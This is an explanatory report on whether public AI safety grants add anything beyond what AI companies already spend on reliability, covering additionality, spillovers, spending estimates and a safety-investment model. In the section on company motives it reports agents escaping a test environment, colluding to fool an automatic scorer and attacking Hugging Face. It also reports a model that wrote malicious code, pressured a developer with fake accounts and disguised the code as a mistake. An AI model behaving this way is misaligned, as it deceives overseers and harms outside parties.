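# What public AI safety funding adds where companies already pay for reliability

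## What does it mean for a public grant to add something?

Governments fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) under several names, including AI safety, AI security and trustworthy AI. This report calls all such funding safety-labelled public money, whatever the work turns out to contain. Some of it pays for reliability work, which makes AI products behave as customers expect, coping with unusual or hostile inputs and filtering out harmful content. Companies that sell AI products also pay for reliability work, because their products need it. Economists who study research have long asked whether public money adds anything in a field that companies already fund, and most of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from their work.

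Suppose a government gives a university team a three-year grant to make chatbots harder to trick. Chatbots refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. The companies that sell the chatbots employ their own staff to find and close the same gaps. After three years, the university team publishes a defence that works, and the companies adopt it. What did the grant change, given that the companies were already working on the problem?

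A grant's additionality is the part of its result that would not have happened without it. Suppose a public grant funds a team that finds a defence. To work out what the grant added, we have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant, and nobody can observe that. If a company engineer would have found the same defence a month later, the grant brought it forward by a month. If a charity would have paid the same team to do the same work, the grant added only whatever the charity did with the money it saved. If the team would have moved on to other topics and the gap the defence closed would still be open, the grant added the whole defence.

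### Extra money, extra results, changed conduct

Additionality can refer to what goes into research or to what comes out. Input additionality is the extra total spending or effort that a grant causes. As simple accounting,

input additionality = G + (P₁ − P₀)

where G is the grant, P₁ is what everyone else spends on the problem once the grant exists, and P₀ is what they would have spent without it. Suppose the grant is $1 million and the chatbot companies, seeing a university at work on the problem, cut $400,000 from their own budgets. Total spending then rises by only $600,000. A fall in private spending caused by public spending on the same thing is crowding out. Had the companies instead spent an extra $300,000 to build on the team's results, total spending would have risen by $1.3 million, and that rise in private spending is crowding in.

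Which of the two is more common has long been disputed. *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from ITIF, a think tank that favours such funding, quotes the Heritage Foundation's complaint that government "crowds out private-sector investment" and replies that public research makes firms' own research more productive by giving them basic knowledge they can all use. Both organisations are advocates. A survey of 35 years of econometric work, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, found the evidence ambivalent overall. It also criticises investigators for often failing to specify what experiment they have in mind, which leaves it unclear what they assume would have happened without the grant.

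Output additionality is the extra useful results that a grant causes. In the chatbot case, it might be one more defence, or the same defence some months sooner. According to teaching slides from fteval, an Austrian platform for evaluating research policy, an evaluator who counts only inputs assumes a clear link between inputs and results, and constant returns to scale, so that twice the money yields twice the results. Neither assumption is safe. If only a few dozen people know how to do the work, a new grant may mostly raise their salaries.

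Evidence from business support suggests that the gap between input and output additionality can be large. *Estimating policy mix effects* (Nana-Cheraa, Roper and Mole, 2023) found that tax incentives had input effects two to three times as large as their output effects. Low-productivity firms showed stronger input additionality and weaker output additionality, so a funder who looked for the largest rise in spending would tend to pick recipients who did less with it. These results are for firms that receive tax relief and may not carry over to university grants, but they do show that finding an increase in total research is separate from finding an increase in what we know.

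A grant can also change how people do research without much changing the amount they do. This is called behavioural additionality, and OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* (2006) recommends that evaluators look for it alongside spending and output, by asking how public support influences the conduct and direction of business research. For example, a chatbot company might begin to share newly found tricks with its rivals because a public project brought their engineers together. SfTI's *Additionality*, from a New Zealand public science programme, extends the idea from firms to research teams and looks for new collaborations between disciplines and organisations.

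The concept is less precisely defined than the other two. *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, a study of how evaluators use it, finds that it lacks a proper unit of analysis, a basic fault that leaves unclear whose behaviour the evaluator should measure, and at what level. Under the New Zealand government's performance framework, for example, a programme demonstrates additionality, as SfTI reports it, when it "funds a coherent set of projects rather than disparate projects". A programme could pass that test without anyone asking what would have happened in its absence.

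Neglectedness is how little money and effort an area receives relative to its importance. Funders care about it mainly as a clue to the marginal return, which is the good done by the next unit of money rather than the average over all money spent. Suppose the first ten researchers on a problem find eight defences and the next ten find one. The average is 0.45 defences per researcher, but the second ten found only 0.1 each. A funder deciding whether to pay for more researchers needs the marginal figure. A neglected area often has a high marginal return because the easier discoveries are still there to make. It may also have none, if nobody yet knows how to make progress, and in that case a grant could fund work that no one else would have paid for and still yield nothing.

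### Three claims that are easy to confuse

With these terms in hand it is possible to separate three claims that people often run together when they discuss public money in a busy field:

1. Companies spend a lot on this area.
2. Companies would have produced this result.
3. The grant did no good.

Heavy company spending does not by itself show that the chatbot grant is useless. Someone who objects to the grant on that basis needs to argue for each step in between.

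Suppose there are ten known methods of tricking a chatbot. Companies employ 200 people to work on the eight that ordinary users come across, because those lead to complaints and bad press. The other two take patience and specialist knowledge, few customers ever meet them, and no company has anyone working on them. The university team of five takes up one of these two. Companies spend heavily on the area as a whole, but that total doesn't show that none of them would have produced the team's defence. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, makes the same distinction for industrial research in general: underinvestment can mean that firms spend the wrong amount, or that they spend it on the wrong mix of things.

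Suppose instead that the team had worked on one of the eight popular methods, and that a company would have found the same defence nine months later. The grant would still have done some good, because users would have had nine months of protection that they would otherwise have lacked. If the company would have kept its defence secret, the team's publication would also have let smaller developers use the defence and let outsiders check whether it works. The grant would have done no good only if the company would have found the defence just as soon and shared it just as widely, and the team's work had taught nobody anything else useful. That can happen, but the objector has not shown it by pointing to a payroll of 200.

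Doing some good does not justify the grant either. The same five people might have done more good working on one of the two methods no company had touched, and a funder with a fixed budget gives up that alternative. "The grant added nothing" and "the grant was not the best use of the money" are different criticisms, and evidence for one may not support the other.

### Why a firm pays for too little research

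Richard Nelson set out the classic reason for public research funding in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow followed three years later. A firm pays for research when it expects to earn back more than the research costs, but society gains whenever the benefits to everyone exceed the cost. The difference between the firm's benefit and everyone's is the spillover, a benefit (or a harm) that reaches people other than the one who pays. Where beneficial spillovers are large, the firm will turn down projects that society would want.

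Knowledge spills over easily because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003) traces this idea to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that a man "who lights his taper at mine receives light without darkening me". Nelson was concerned above all with basic research, whose results find uses in many fields, most of them outside the business of the firm that paid. A firm with many product lines is more likely to be able to use the results, so it has more reason to pay. But Nelson accepted that private research will run at about the right level where a firm can predict an invention and capture its full value, and this limit to the argument matters for reliability work.

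Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect firms to invest too little in research. First, research is risky, and firms cannot insure against failure because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. Second, a firm can capture only part of the value of what it discovers. In Arrow's example, a metal turns out to resist heat. A patent holder might charge those who use the metal, but no workable patent law could charge another inventor who hears the news and tests chemically related metals. Third, knowledge has increasing returns in use. Once it exists, its efficient price is close to zero, but nobody would pay to produce knowledge that sells at that price. Selling knowledge privately is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge its worth before learning it and have no need to pay afterward.

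Arrow set the leakage aside and showed that the incentive to invent falls short even when the inventor has perfect control over the invention. In a hypothetical example, a product costs $10 to make, and competing producers sell 100 a day at that price. Daily sales fall by 10 for every $1 increase in price and rise by 10 for every $1 cut. An invention lowers the cost to $8.

- If anyone could use the invention free of charge, the price would drop to $8, sales would rise to 120, and society would gain $220 a day.
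- An inventor who licenses it to the competing producers can charge at most $2 a unit, and earns $200.
- A monopolist who makes the product alone would go from selling 50 at $15 to selling 60 at $14. Daily profit rises from $250 to $360, a gain of only $110.

The monopolist gains least because it was already earning well. Arrow concluded that firms would underinvest in research, especially basic research, and that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance part of it. His rule was to spend on research until the expected marginal social benefit equals that of the best alternative use. He thought this calculation was so uncertain that funders could probably do no better than extrapolate from past returns.

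Innovators capture one-third to one-half of the total benefit of their innovations, according to Lumen Learning's economics text *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*. That share is large enough that companies can do a great deal of research, even if they do less than would be best for society. The Effective Altruism Forum post *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* starts from the puzzle that American firms spend far more on research than their government does, even though much of the benefit goes to others. The Nelson and Arrow argument is therefore consistent with companies working on chatbot defences, but predicts that they will stop while further work would still be worth its cost to society.

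*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) suggests that basic research deserves a much larger subsidy than applied research, the kind that aims at a specific need. The paper fitted an economic model to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006 and estimated that firms fail to take into account 68% of the spillovers that basic research sends across industries. In the same model, firms did too much applied research. A uniform subsidy made that excess worse, whereas the best policy subsidised basic research at 49% and applied research at 11%. These figures depend on the model, but the direction of the result weakens the case for funding reliability work, because much of that work aims at a specific need of a specific product.

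The chatbot grant may be more than applied research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) conceded that the early paper had drawn the line between basic and applied research too sharply. Much research, including some in computer science, seeks deep understanding with a practical problem in mind. A team that asks why language models fall for tricks is doing this kind of research. Nelson had also come to think it simplistic to explain public research only by market failure, because universities have their own traditions and strengths, including making their findings fully public. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on government support for computing, likewise emphasizes how open research guides and complements what companies do privately.

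Some people reject this whole line of thought. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is a critical review of the biochemist Terence Kealey, who holds that economies organise themselves well if left alone and that governments are almost always incompetent. One can accept all of Arrow's reasoning about firms and still share some of Kealey's worry about governments, since a shortfall in private research does not guarantee that a ministry will fill it with the right projects.

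### What the word "safety" covers

All of this is harder to apply because "AI safety" covers several kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI in fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, the unreliability of AI products, the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. It discusses reliability and loss of control in the same chapter, on malfunctions. The scope also changed between editions, with the 2026 report leaving out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts that the 2025 report covered.

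A customer who buys a chatbot will pay for one that answers correctly, but has little reason to pay extra to prevent strangers from using it to plan attacks on other people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, where market forces give a company reason to take care, from catastrophic non-product accidents, where they give it much less. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has a stake in the conclusion. But the distinction follows from the ordinary economics of spillovers, because the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale.

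The same project can reduce both a risk that customers pay to avoid and one that they don't. A defence that stops a chatbot from insulting a bank's customers may also stop it from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Companies also pay attention to the second danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. So companies may already be working on some risks that no customer pays to avoid, and a funder has to find out which ones.

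Labels can also mislead funders, as they can with subsidies for basic research. Akcigit and colleagues note that firms might describe applied work as basic to collect the higher subsidy, and they calculate that their preferred policy still produces gains as long as less than about half of the research is misclassified. With safety, the same problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A team that improves a chatbot's reliability can truthfully call its work AI safety, and so can a team that studies how an AI system might escape human control. A ministry that records both grants under one heading cannot tell from its accounts how much it spent on work that customers were already paying for.

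## How much do companies and governments spend on AI safety and reliability?

AI companies break down their published costs by what they bought, such as computing power, rather than by purpose. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a company's safety budget from other evidence, and not all of that evidence measures the same thing.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances, so the filing looked like the best chance yet to learn how much Anthropic spends on safety and reliability. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced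 AI responsibly.

Summaries of the accounts give a very large figure for computing and no figure for safety. For the first half of 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, alongside the expense in its title. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, also draws on an amendment that the company filed on 2 November. It gives these totals for the first nine months of the year:

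- Revenue was $33.242 billion.
- Compute and infrastructure cost $18.808 billion.
- The operating loss was $1.260 billion.

Adding the loss to the revenue gives total operating costs of about $34.5 billion. Computing took about 55% of this, and roughly $15.7 billion went on everything else, including staff. Safety spending presumably falls into both categories, since safety researchers' salaries are staff costs, while the computer time for their experiments and for filtering customers' requests is a computing cost.

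The research group Epoch AI has tried to divide AI companies' spending into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else, but it has no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate out staff costs either. It put the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. The comparison with 2026 is rough because the two totals come from different kinds of source, but Anthropic seems to have spent more than three times as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. When total spending grows that fast, a company can spend much more on safety than it did a year earlier while giving it a smaller share of its budget.

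OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, but the results don't show how much of the computing was used for safety research.

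The wording of a stock-market filing is not much help either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has a reason to do that when addressing investors, who may see such costs as lost profit. It might describe its safety work more generously to a government or to a researcher it hoped to hire.

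### Counting safety staff

Without a cost figure, one alternative is to count people. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

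Companies vary widely around this average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 6% of its staff.

Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover several jobs: alignment research (studying whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policing how customers use the model, and policy work. A count of all four groups would be much larger than a count of alignment researchers alone, and a reader cannot tell which groups are in the 373.

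Counting only full-time roles also misses people who do some safety work alongside other duties. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the total by more than a quarter. The ratio can also go out of date quickly. Mentat notes that shortly after the column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026.

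The 3.4% is an average share of staff across four companies, so it is a poor guide to a single company's spending. Applying it to Anthropic's costs for the first nine months of 2026 would give about $1.2 billion. But more than half the money goes on computing, and a small team that trains large models for its experiments may cost more than a large team that reads transcripts.

### Counting publications

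Published research is easier to observe than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind index only to 2023.

The author used a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. A program then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety items over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

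The safety share of Anthropic's publications may have fallen because, as the author says, the product side of the company began to publish more, rather than because the company moved researchers away from safety. If a company publishes ten safety papers every year and its other publications grow from ten to thirty, the safety share falls from 50% to 25%, even though the company is doing as much safety research as before.

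Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because the items counted are so different. The count comes to about six posts a year for OpenAI, 17 for Anthropic and 78 papers for DeepMind. A post on a company's main blog may announce a year of work by a large team, while an index entry may be a short paper by two people. The author considers this mismatch the study's biggest fault, and thinks DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to the true share of researchers' time.

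The rounding can also distort the count. If the language model gave each of ten papers a 40% chance of being about safety, the program would count none of them, even though the model's estimates imply about four. At 60% each, it would count all ten. Borderline papers are likely to include work on robustness, such as training a model to resist hostile prompts, and how that work is classified matters most here. A company may also publish little of what it learns while fixing its own products, so a publication count probably understates reliability work.

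### Asking the companies

The most direct way to learn what companies spend is to ask them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of them answered its survey for the summer edition: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai.

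One question asked companies for almost exactly the information a public funder would want. It asked them to name their technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), from more fundamental research, such as studying a model's internal workings.

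Only Z.ai, which is outside Olson's count, gave a number. It reported more than ten technical staff, all in a team devoted to immediate product safety, which is reliability work. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including work on dangerous capabilities and on making models' reasoning easier to inspect. Anthropic named four teams and said it had more, while Meta named two. The published table appears to contain no answer from Google DeepMind.

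The index is more useful for checking whether a company has a safety team. In its recommendations for xAI, the index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which is consistent with Mentat's figure of two or three people. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, but the grades don't measure spending. The Future of Life Institute based them on 37 indicators that also cover whistleblowing, privacy and the military use of AI. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy while spending almost nothing.

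### How far the total moves when reliability counts

The estimates so far are mostly meant to cover people whose main job is safety. Reliability work involves many more people and a great deal of computing, but no company totals are available for this comparison for spending on content moderation or on the tools that filter and monitor models.

If one in fifty of the other employees at Olson's four companies worked on robustness, filtering or moderation, counting them as safety staff would raise the total from 373 to about 590, or 5% of the workforce. If one in ten did, the total would be more than 1,400, or 13%. Both fractions are hypothetical, but they show that a modest change in what counts as safety can nearly quadruple the total.

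Computing could change the total even more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents. A second AI model, about as capable as the company's best, reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company policy. This monitor runs at its highest reasoning setting across all standard internal deployments of these agents. It might need only a few engineers to maintain, so it would add little to a headcount, but it uses computing power every time an agent works.

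If monitors and filters took 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026, that would be $188 million. At 5%, it would be $940 million. The real share could be outside this range, but even $188 million would be a large sum for a public research programme.

Some of the cost of keeping a product safe is lost revenue, which doesn't appear as spending. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, according to Sacra. If the company had cut off all of these customers, it would have lost that income. The figure doesn't measure dangerous use, because a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone. But it suggests that enforcing the rules could cost a company far more than the salaries of the people who do it.

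It may not be possible to fully separate spending on safety from spending on product development. Sacra reports that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Only customers in trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences can use Mythos. An engineer who builds those safeguards reduces the risk of misuse and also creates the difference between the two products, so an accountant could reasonably record that engineer's salary under either category.

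### Britain's plan of October 2026

Governments do publish sums by programme, but the labels are no more precise. On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a set of AI allocations. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists four security programmes among them, totalling £415 million. Reuters valued the whole package at about £600 million, or $800 million. At that exchange rate, the four programmes come to about $550 million.

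The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, receives £120 million (about $160 million) for testing, research and technical standards. Of the four programmes, this is the closest to what most people mean by AI safety research. It is also the hardest to classify, because some of the work overlaps with what companies already pay for. Companies test their own models and let outside evaluators test them too, but they mostly do not pay for a public body to develop standards or examine several rival companies' models. EconoTimes gives the allocation as one sum, without separating the institute's own work from grants to researchers elsewhere.

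Two programmes deal with cybersecurity. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, a new centre for finding vulnerabilities, receives £70 million. The National Cyber Shield receives £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. Companies already pay for this kind of protection, and AI developers have begun to sell it. Anthropic, for example, offers business customers a tool that searches their code for weaknesses and proposes repairs. The challenge fund seems closest to this existing market. It is less clear how much the rest of the funding overlaps with it, because a national centre may protect public services that would not have bought such a tool.

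The National AI Biosecurity Initiative, at £165 million, is the largest of the four. It includes £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures, which AI companies mostly do not buy. A vaccine or surveillance system would help against natural outbreaks as well as pathogens designed with AI, so counting the whole £65 million as AI safety would overstate what the government spends on AI in particular.

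The other £100 million will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Together, these contributions could be worth twice the government's spending on the lab. However, they are not cash, and a credit worth £1 at the company's usual price may cost the company much less than £1 to provide.

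A further £206 million goes to items that few people would call safety, including a fund for British AI businesses, a chip-design academy, a prize, and £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. The International AI Safety Report treats effects on jobs as one of the risks of AI, so someone using its definition might count part of the institute's funding as safety spending.

The public total therefore varies about as much as the company total, depending on what counts as AI safety. It is £120 million if only the AI Security Institute counts, £285 million with biosecurity added, and £415 million with cybersecurity as well. Adding every itemised allocation gives £621 million, though the government did not present that sum as a total.

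EconoTimes gives no period for the institute's £120 million ($160 million). If the money covers several years, the annual amount is much smaller. Even if the institute spent all of it in one year, it would be less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in nine months. A company could therefore match the institute's budget by redirecting a very small part of its own. The comparison does not show that Anthropic outspends the institute on safety, because almost all of that computing, as far as anyone can tell, was for other things.

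The comparison leaves out public programmes in the United States, the European Union and Canada. It also leaves out British money outside the October plan, such as the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research. Total public spending is therefore higher than the British figures, but they don't show by how much.

### Money from foundations and company giving

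Philanthropic money also makes an area less neglected. The largest pledge here comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to two areas: health and curing disease, and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational safety research.

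The foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within twelve months of March 2026. That is about six times the British institute's allocation, but only part of it is for AI resilience, and OpenAI did not say how much. The foundation is also not a wholly separate source of money, since one of OpenAI's founders leads its resilience work. Independent testing of AI companies funded by a foundation with such close ties to one of them may not serve the same purpose as government-funded testing.

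It is even harder to tell how much of Anthropic's giving goes to AI safety. According to Sacra, the company recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If even a tenth of that reached safety research, it would exceed the $160 million for the AI Security Institute. But the charge doesn't show which causes the donations supported, and they may have gone to charities that don't work on AI.

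Companies also make small research grants of the kind a government might make. OpenAI set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, a topic clearly linked to its own product. It received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per application. Many proposals may have been weak, but the response suggests that more researchers wanted to work on this problem than OpenAI was willing to fund.

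### The figures side by side

The table groups spending by the kind of work it pays for, so a company's whole computing bill does not appear next to a government's safety budget. Dollar values for British sums use Reuters' approximate exchange rate. "No figure" means the sum is missing from the comparison, not that it is zero.

| Kind of work | Companies | British plan, October 2026 | Foundations |
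|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, research and standards for AI systems | No figure in money; about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, on an undisclosed definition | £120 million ($160 million), period not given | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion; share not given |
| Filtering, moderation and monitoring of AI products | No figure; each 1% of Anthropic's nine-month computing bill would be $188 million | No separate allocation | No figure |
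| Cybersecurity | No figure | £130 million ($170 million), period not given | No figure |
| Biosecurity | Up to £200 million ($270 million) in credits, access and support for the British lab | £165 million ($220 million), period not given | No figure |
| Public programmes outside the British plan | Not applicable | No figure for ARIA, the United States, the European Union or Canada | Not applicable |

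## Why do companies pay for reliability, and where does the motive stop?

Company accounts do not separate reliability work from other work, so a funder estimating what companies would do unaided has to reason partly from their motives. A company has a reason to prevent failures that would lose it sales, damage its reputation or bring legal penalties, but many of the harms that AI can do to others harm the developer very little.

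### How a failure costs the company

Customers pay for products that work. Suppose an accounting firm gives 1,000 tasks a month to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Each failed task costs the firm $200 to fix. If the developer cuts the failure rate from 5% to 3%, the firm saves $4,000 a month, and the developer can charge for part of that saving. But if the agent's mistakes look like correct work, the firm has no reason to pay more for a better agent until the mistakes come to light.

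A developer has some reason to protect even people and companies that aren't its customers, because publicity about harming them can put off future customers and staff. This wasn't enough to prevent an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. OpenAI has said that its teams saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

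The law can impose costs directly, through fines and damages, or indirectly, by making companies disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes the second approach for developers of the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Under liability law, a company that faces a 1% chance of paying $50 million in damages should be willing to spend up to $500,000 to remove that chance, or more if its owners dislike risk.

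### Harm that never reaches the company's accounts

Companies have the least motive to pay for reliability when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer or seller, as with any harmful spillover. Some customers even want the harm to happen. For example, a fraudster who pays for a chatbot benefits if its safeguards fail.

An agent can also harm outsiders while doing what its user asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattack skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure a human developer to add it to a software project. It then passed the code off as an innocent mistake, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*. If a paying customer had ordered such an attack, the project's developer and users would have suffered the damage, while the customer might have been satisfied.

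Delay and poor evidence weaken the motive further. Suppose a flaw in AI-written code will cause $1 million of damage in ten years, and there is a one in five chance that anyone will trace it to the company that made the model. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would value its expected liability at about $77,000 today, so it would not spend $100,000 to prevent the flaw. At the same discount rate, the full damage comes to about $386,000, so society would still gain from spending the $100,000.

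A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability is limited for very large harms. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, at least nine-tenths of the loss falls on others, and the developer has little financial reason to prepare for that part. Insurance might help by charging the developer a yearly premium for the risk of an unlikely disaster, but someone has to estimate the cost first. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

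Arrow's problem returns when rivals can copy what a company learns. A company that discovers how to stop agents cheating can publish the method and improve its competitors' products, or keep it secret and leave its competitors' customers exposed to the cheating. The company has a commercial reason to keep the method secret if it helps sell the product, and less reason to look for it in the first place if it doesn't.

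Companies may also release products before they finish testing them because they expect rivals to do the same. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend two more months on tests. If both test, each earns $100 million. If only one tests, it earns $60 million and its faster rival earns $130 million. If neither tests, each earns $80 million. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and each earns $20 million less than if both had tested.

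The expected cost of an incident reduces the profits of any company that skips the tests. If that cost is $40 million, the faster company earns $90 million, less than the $100 million it could have earned by testing. If the cost is only $10 million, skipping the tests is still more profitable. A race therefore most weakens precautions against harms that cost the company little, such as harms to outsiders and harms that nobody can trace. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face attack, telling Axios that the industry needs agreed rules, enforced uniformly and fairly.

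### One provider and many buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety the market would supply in a common arrangement, where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but occasionally gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting data for extra safety training.

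They act in this order:

1. The provider chooses n, the number of data points it will collect.
2. Each agency negotiates its access fee separately with the provider.
3. Each agency chooses k, the number of data points it will add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and consumer demand then sets the prices.

At every step, each party maximises its own profit, knowing what has already happened and anticipating what will follow. The cost to an agency of each unit it sells is

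unit cost = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **a** is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that more data could not prevent.
- **b** is the additional unit cost when nobody has done any extra safety training.
- **k + (n + 1)^ρ** is the effective amount of safety data. The 1 stands for the safety the model had to begin with.
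- **ρ**, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's particular task.
- **β**, which is greater than 0, measures how quickly accidents become rarer as effective data grows.

Suppose a is 50 cents, b is 2 cents and β is ½. With no extra training, the unit cost is 52 cents. An effective 100 data points bring it down to 50.2 cents, but it takes 400 to reach 50.1. Because the gains shrink, an agency stops collecting once another data point would cost more than it saves. Let λ be what a data point costs the agency, and let A be the profit it loses for each $1 rise in its unit cost. The agency then aims for a total of

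(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

effective data points. If λ is $10 and A is $1 million, the target is 100. The agency counts whatever the provider has supplied towards the target and collects the rest itself. If the provider's data is worth 50 points to the agency, it adds 50. If the provider's data is worth 60, it adds 40, and its chatbot is no safer than before.

Competition makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency that lowers its costs takes business from its rivals and does not count their losses. Suppose there are ten agencies, and Tsoy's measure of how easily customers switch between them is ½ on a scale from 0 to 1. With the other numbers as above, industry profit would be highest at about 40 effective data points per agency, rather than the 100 that competition produces. If we also count the benefit to consumers of cheaper and more plentiful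 products, the best figure rises to about 96, so on this measure the competing agencies come close to the right amount.

More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because each additional agency takes profit from the others and so reduces how much each wants to invest. The measure of consumer benefit leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes this harm, the best level of investment can go up or down. This is because safety training makes each sale less dangerous, but it also lowers costs and so increases sales, each of which carries some risk that training cannot remove.

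The provider's data helps every agency at once, but the provider receives only part of what they gain. Suppose ρ is ½, a data point costs the provider $1, and the provider charges each agency a flat fee equal to half of the agency's gain from using the model. The provider will collect 624 data points, worth 25 to each agency, and each agency will add 75 of its own. Given how the agencies respond, the industry would do best if the provider collected 2,499, worth 50 to each agency. The chatbots would be equally safe, but the industry would spend $7,499 on data instead of $8,124 because the agencies would duplicate less work.

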